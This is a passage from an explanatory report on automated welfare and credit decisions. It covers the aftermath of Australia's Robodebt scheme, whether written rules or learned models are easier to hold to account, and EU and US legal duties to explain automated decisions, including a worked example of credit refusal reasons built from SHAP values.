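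The royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes several later chances to stop. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but carried on with the others, which was easier because the rulings were not public. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the averaging was unlawful, and officials left its advice in draft. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General also concluded that the averaging was unlawful and a recipient took the case to court.

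The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also criticized the department for adding a 10 percent fee to people's debts without evidence that they had failed to report anything. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled another $1.751 billion in debts. The inquiry heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*.

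An earlier class action had paid about $112 million in compensation. Its lawyers appealed for more when the commission uncovered evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved this in June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers expected to start paying people in October. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

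The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager in the department that paid benefits, had intentionally misled officials in the policy department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, of the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorized work on the proposal and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions in its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

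### Where the faults lay

Robodebt had the clearest fault in the decision boundary itself. Because the rule was readable, the policy lawyers could see that an annual average was the wrong quantity without a model file or test cases, and they saw it before the scheme had produced any debts. They would have had much more trouble finding such a mistake in hundreds of boosted trees. The process failed after the lawyers' warning. Officials hid the warning from Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and recipients got notices that they couldn't check.

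The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation is a warning against relying too much on rules that people can read. Glenn examined the rules behind the software and reported that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. That qualification obscured the main problem, which was that the department usually lacked the fortnightly income data the law required. Glenn published cases in which averaging had gone badly wrong and asked for a large sample of debts to be tested, but ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Checking that software follows its rules does not establish that the rules are lawful, and the officials who knew most about their lawfulness misled the Ombudsman.

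In Rotterdam, a readable model might have exposed some of the bias earlier. A reviewer could have seen scores rise for young people on an EBM's age curve, but would have had to look through 315 curves. The EBM would still have had only 52 people under 27 to learn from, and the biased selection of past cases would have distorted it just as much. Amsterdam's model was readable and had a twentieth of the features, but the city still learned of the model's worst problems from the pilot.

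Bad data also caused problems under written rules. A correct rule for detecting unemployment fraud will flag innocent people if it runs on corrupt records, and the employment dates that Robodebt took from tax records often covered longer periods than people had actually worked. Neither written nor learned boundaries protect people from bad data, so someone needs to check the records before they are acted on.

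The harm depended heavily on what happened after a system flagged someone. Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the municipalities with the scorecard used scores to decide whom to investigate. Investigations could be intrusive and distressing, but a person still had to find something wrong before anyone lost money. In MiDAS and Robodebt, the output became a debt unless the claimant could disprove it. Both used written rules, but an agency could just as easily send out debts from a boosted model. The greater harm in Michigan and Australia is therefore poor evidence that written rules are more dangerous.

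Written rules did not make it easier for outsiders to get access to the systems. Reporters eventually ran Rotterdam's 500-tree model on their own computers, while lawyers in Michigan may never have seen the rules they were fighting in court. In Australia, the full story came out only when a royal commission with legal powers obtained more than 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses. Access depended on what officials were willing to release, or what a court or commission could make them release.

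Robodebt is the only one of the five systems in which an official body publicly found named people at fault. More than a decade after work on the scheme began, the body found that they had misled other officials, but it found nobody corrupt for choosing to average people's income. Because the rule was written down, investigators could ask who had known it was unlawful, but they needed emails, legal advice and compelled testimony to find out.

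The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions for independent experts to examine, and that people affected have a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems for fairness, bias and technical faults. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms made or planned since protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the government had still not committed to transparency rules or safeguards for automated decisions when an independent member of parliament introduced a bill in 2026 to put both recommendations into law.

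## What the law requires of rules and learned models

Lenders and public agencies in the European Union already have to explain some automated decisions, and American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. The laws and guidance below call for reasons, documentation or tests, but none of them requires a model that people can read. Some of them do not apply to most written rules.

| Law or guidance | Main demand | Covers written rules? | Status in December 2026 |
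|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Explanation of fully automated decisions | Yes | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Documentation, testing, human oversight | Mostly no | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the AI system's role in a decision | Mostly no | Applies on paper, but may have no effect yet |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific main reasons for refusing credit | Yes | In force |
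| US bank guidance on models | Validation, monitoring, documentation | Only some | Advisory, revised in April 2026 |

### A refused phone contract in Austria

The GDPR gives people special rights when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as when a website automatically refuses a loan. One is the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, decided what that phrase means.

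A mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found that CK was not creditworthy. The agency later told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent with this explanation suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the agency's explanation was sufficient, so CK went to court again.

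An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the agency should disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the explanation. These disclosures would reveal the scorecard itself if the agency used a points system, or every threshold and leaf value if it used a boosted model.

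The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The agency must give the explanation even if its calculation is complex. CK must be able to tell which of her data the agency used, and the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

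A file of 500 trees would therefore fail as an explanation, even though it is complete. The court did not rule specifically on lists of weights. A short scorecard showing CK's points and the pass mark would probably be enough, since she could work out what would have changed the result. A list of 315 weights is hardly concise, and a list of any length without her own values or the pass mark would not tell her why she failed. The "equal weighting" statement did not tell her that, and a ranking of features by importance would not either.

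Boosted trees can meet the court's test. An agency can change one fact in CK's record, run the model again and tell her whether the result would have been different. SHAP values are a riskier basis for the explanation, because the feature with the largest value may not be the one that determined the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A judge's expert could therefore check the short explanation against the full model, which the customer can't do alone.

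This right applies only to automated decisions, whether a person wrote the rule or an algorithm learned it. An EU agency that issued debts by Robodebt's method, with no person deciding, would have to explain them. It is less clear whether the right covers systems like Rotterdam's, which only chose whom to investigate. But in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An organization therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

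### Which written rules count as AI

The EU's AI Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems with some autonomy that, among other things, infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain which systems the European Commission considers excluded. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

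Boosted trees clearly count as AI, since the Commission's examples include fraud detection systems trained on labeled transactions. By the same reasoning, an EBM or a four-line rule list from CORELS also counts as AI, however easy it is to read. The invented hospital's written rule does not count as AI, because it is a fixed instruction that involves no learning, reasoning or modeling.

Larger rule sets are harder to classify. The Commission counts expert systems as AI if they draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded, and gives early programs for medical diagnosis as an example. Yet it also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Suppose a welfare agency has 200 written rules. Software that checks them in a fixed order is probably not AI, but software that combines them using a reasoning engine may be, even if both reach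 the same decision for each claimant.

The legal status of simple statistical models is also unclear. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". A lender might read this as exempting a scorecard fitted by logistic regression, but the examples that follow are physics simulations and satellite bandwidth, which have little in common with deciding who gets a loan. When the Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

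The preamble also excludes systems only if their rules were defined "solely" by people. A committee that chose a respiratory rate of 25 after reading the research would meet that condition. But if an algorithm found the 25 in patient records and the committee copied it onto a card, the hospital would have trouble claiming that people alone had defined the rule. A record of who chose each threshold, and how, could therefore determine whether the Act applies.

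A written rule set can thus be exempt from duties that apply to a learned model doing the same job. Under this definition, Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's models would count as AI. The Dutch fraud scorecard and Robodebt probably would not, although nobody had validated the scorecard and Robodebt was unlawful. The exemption makes some sense for short rules that the public can read and challenge, but agencies can qualify for it without publishing their rules. It also gives agencies a reason to prefer written rules regardless of how well they work.

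### High-risk duties and their new dates

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. An annex to the Act, Annex III, lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding whether they can receive public benefits. The developer of such a system must:

- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- check the quality of the data and test the system's accuracy;
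- give users enough information to interpret the output;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it.

A lender could meet all of these duties with boosted trees. A readable model would make the third and fourth duties easier to meet, but a developer can also help users interpret a score by documenting its error rates, its known weaknesses and what the threshold means.

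These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which can include hospital alarms that count as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national bodies needed to check compliance were running late.

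The Act gives older systems more time. A boosted model that a private lender starts using in November 2027 will be subject to the high-risk rules only if the lender later makes significant changes to its design. Lawyers may well disagree about whether routine retraining counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

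Article 86 gives people a separate right to an explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organization that made the decision to explain its main elements and the system's role in it. Unlike the GDPR right, this right covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, so it could matter more to welfare claimants whose cases a person decides.

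It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus didn't delay it, and under *Article 113* of the amended Act, provisions without their own date have applied since August 2, 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk won't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the annex already identifies the systems, while an agency could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

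The Omnibus also makes it easier to test AI systems for bias. It gives developers and users of many more AI systems a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But this applies only to AI, so an agency checking whether its written rule flags one ethnic group too often would need a different legal basis for using the same data.

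### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. A lender has 30 days to announce its decision once an application is complete. It can't tell an applicant only that they failed to reach the qualifying score, according to the regulation's text, as quoted by BankersOnline.

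The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the details in its official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must be the principal ones and must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- A lender must disclose a principal factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car.
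- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- If one fact leads to automatic refusal, such as a past bankruptcy, the lender must name that fact.

A lender with a written rule can meet the last requirement by copying out the condition that applied. A lender that uses scores has more work to do, and the CFPB describes two acceptable methods. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average for all applicants and the other uses the average for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

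These methods suit a scorecard, where each factor has its own points. In a boosted model, one leaf value can depend on several factors, so the lender first has to divide the score among them. It can do this with SHAP values, using either group of applicants as the reference. It could also replace the applicant's values one at a time with the group's typical value, rerunning the model for each replacement. The commentary doesn't mention boosted trees or how to divide an effect that two factors produce only in combination.

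The CFPB once gave more specific advice on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the bureau held that lenders may not use a black box that prevents them from accurately identifying the reasons for a refusal. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking reasons on the bureau's sample form is enough only if those reasons are specific and are the main ones.

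The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars only interpreted the law. The duty to give accurate and specific reasons remains in Regulation B and its commentary, so a lender that can't find out why its model refused someone is still in breach.

Lenders now have less reason under Regulation B to test their models for unequal results. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group without intent to discriminate. The changes Cooley lists do not affect refusal notices. Indirect discrimination remains a concern, however. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment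 records can act as proxies in unfair lending.

Some states are adding their own requirements. From January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). If a bank uses AI to refuse a loan or account, it will also have to show the customer all the data the AI used and let them correct mistakes. This helps customers whose data is wrong, but a customer whose data is correct could receive hundreds of data points without learning which ones affected the decision.

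### One refusal with two sets of reasons

A hypothetical lender uses a boosted model to predict whether applicants will repay credit card debt. The model starts each score at 0.8 and adds the outputs of three trees. The lender approves applicants who score above 0.

- Tree 1 gives +1.2 if the applicant uses less than 50 percent of their existing card limits and their oldest account is at least 5 years old. Otherwise it gives −0.8.
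- Tree 2 gives −0.3 if the applicant has applied for credit three or more times in the past six months, and +0.3 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives −0.1 if the applicant uses 80 percent or more of their limits, and +0.1 otherwise.

An applicant uses 85 percent of their credit limits, has a 2-year-old account and has made four recent applications. The score is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, so the lender refuses the application.

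To find the reasons, the lender computes SHAP values against a typical applicant, who uses 30 percent of their limits, has a 10-year-old account and scores 2.4. It then repeats the calculation against an applicant who only just passed, who uses 60 percent of their limits, has a 2-year-old account and scores 0.4. Both have made one application. A real lender would average over many people in each group.

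| Factor | SHAP value against typical applicant | SHAP value against barely approved applicant | Score if only this factor matched the typical applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of limits in use | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 (refused) |
| Age of oldest account | −1.0 | 0 | −0.4 (refused) |
| Recent applications | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 (approved) |

If the lender uses the typical applicant, its notice might read:

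> We are unable to approve your application for a credit card. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Share of your existing card limits in use
> 2. Age of your oldest account
> 3. Number of recent applications for credit

Someone who received this notice would probably start by paying down their cards. If they cut their card use from 85 to 30 percent and reapplied with everything else unchanged, the model would still refuse them, because tree 1 also requires an older account. Of the listed reasons, only the third, the number of recent applications, could have reversed the decision if it alone had been different. With two recent applications instead of four, the score would have been 0.2.

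If the lender compares the applicant with the person who barely passed, recent applications become the first reason, the share of limits in use becomes the second, and the age of the account is no longer listed. The CFPB accepts both comparison groups for scorecards, so two lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different reasons. The accounting of leaf values described earlier would produce a third list.

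Any set of facts that guarantees this refusal must include the recent applications, but a notice limited to two reasons, ranked by comparison with the typical applicant, would leave them out.

A lender can list every factor when there are only three, but in a model with hundreds of features, four could easily make larger contributions than the one that settled the decision. The notice might still comply with Regulation B, because the commentary does not define a principal reason as one whose change would reverse the refusal. To help the applicant, the lender could rerun the model and add: "We would have approved this application if you had made no more than two applications for credit in the past six months." This is close to the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested might be enough in the EU. The applicant can also act on it by waiting for old applications to drop out of the count.

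That sentence doesn't fully explain the decision either, because the applicant would also have passed with both low card use and an older account. Someone who believes the record of their account's age is wrong needs to know that the age mattered, so the best notice would include both the ranked factors and the change.

### Bank guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors are more interested in whether models work. From 2011, the standard American guidance was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the two other main federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

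The new guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which includes boosted trees. It advises banks to compare a model's predictions with what later happened, watch for declining performance and keep adequate documentation. Independent experts should challenge the model, and they need enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Banks should also specify who is responsible for each stage of a model's life. Where a theoretical account of a model is impractical, the regulators suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. A bank could therefore support an XGBoost model with SHAP values or a comparison with an EBM, without having to switch to the EBM.

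As in the EU, many written rules fall outside the guidance, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It does not cover a rule that refuses everyone under 18, but it could cover a scorecard whose weights rest on a theory of default, even if experts chose every weight. For models that depend heavily on expert judgment, the regulators recommend checking that judgment against actual outcomes.

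The guidance has little force by itself. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the regulators say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank of any size that can't give accurate reasons for its refusals would violate Regulation B, even if it had validated its model well.
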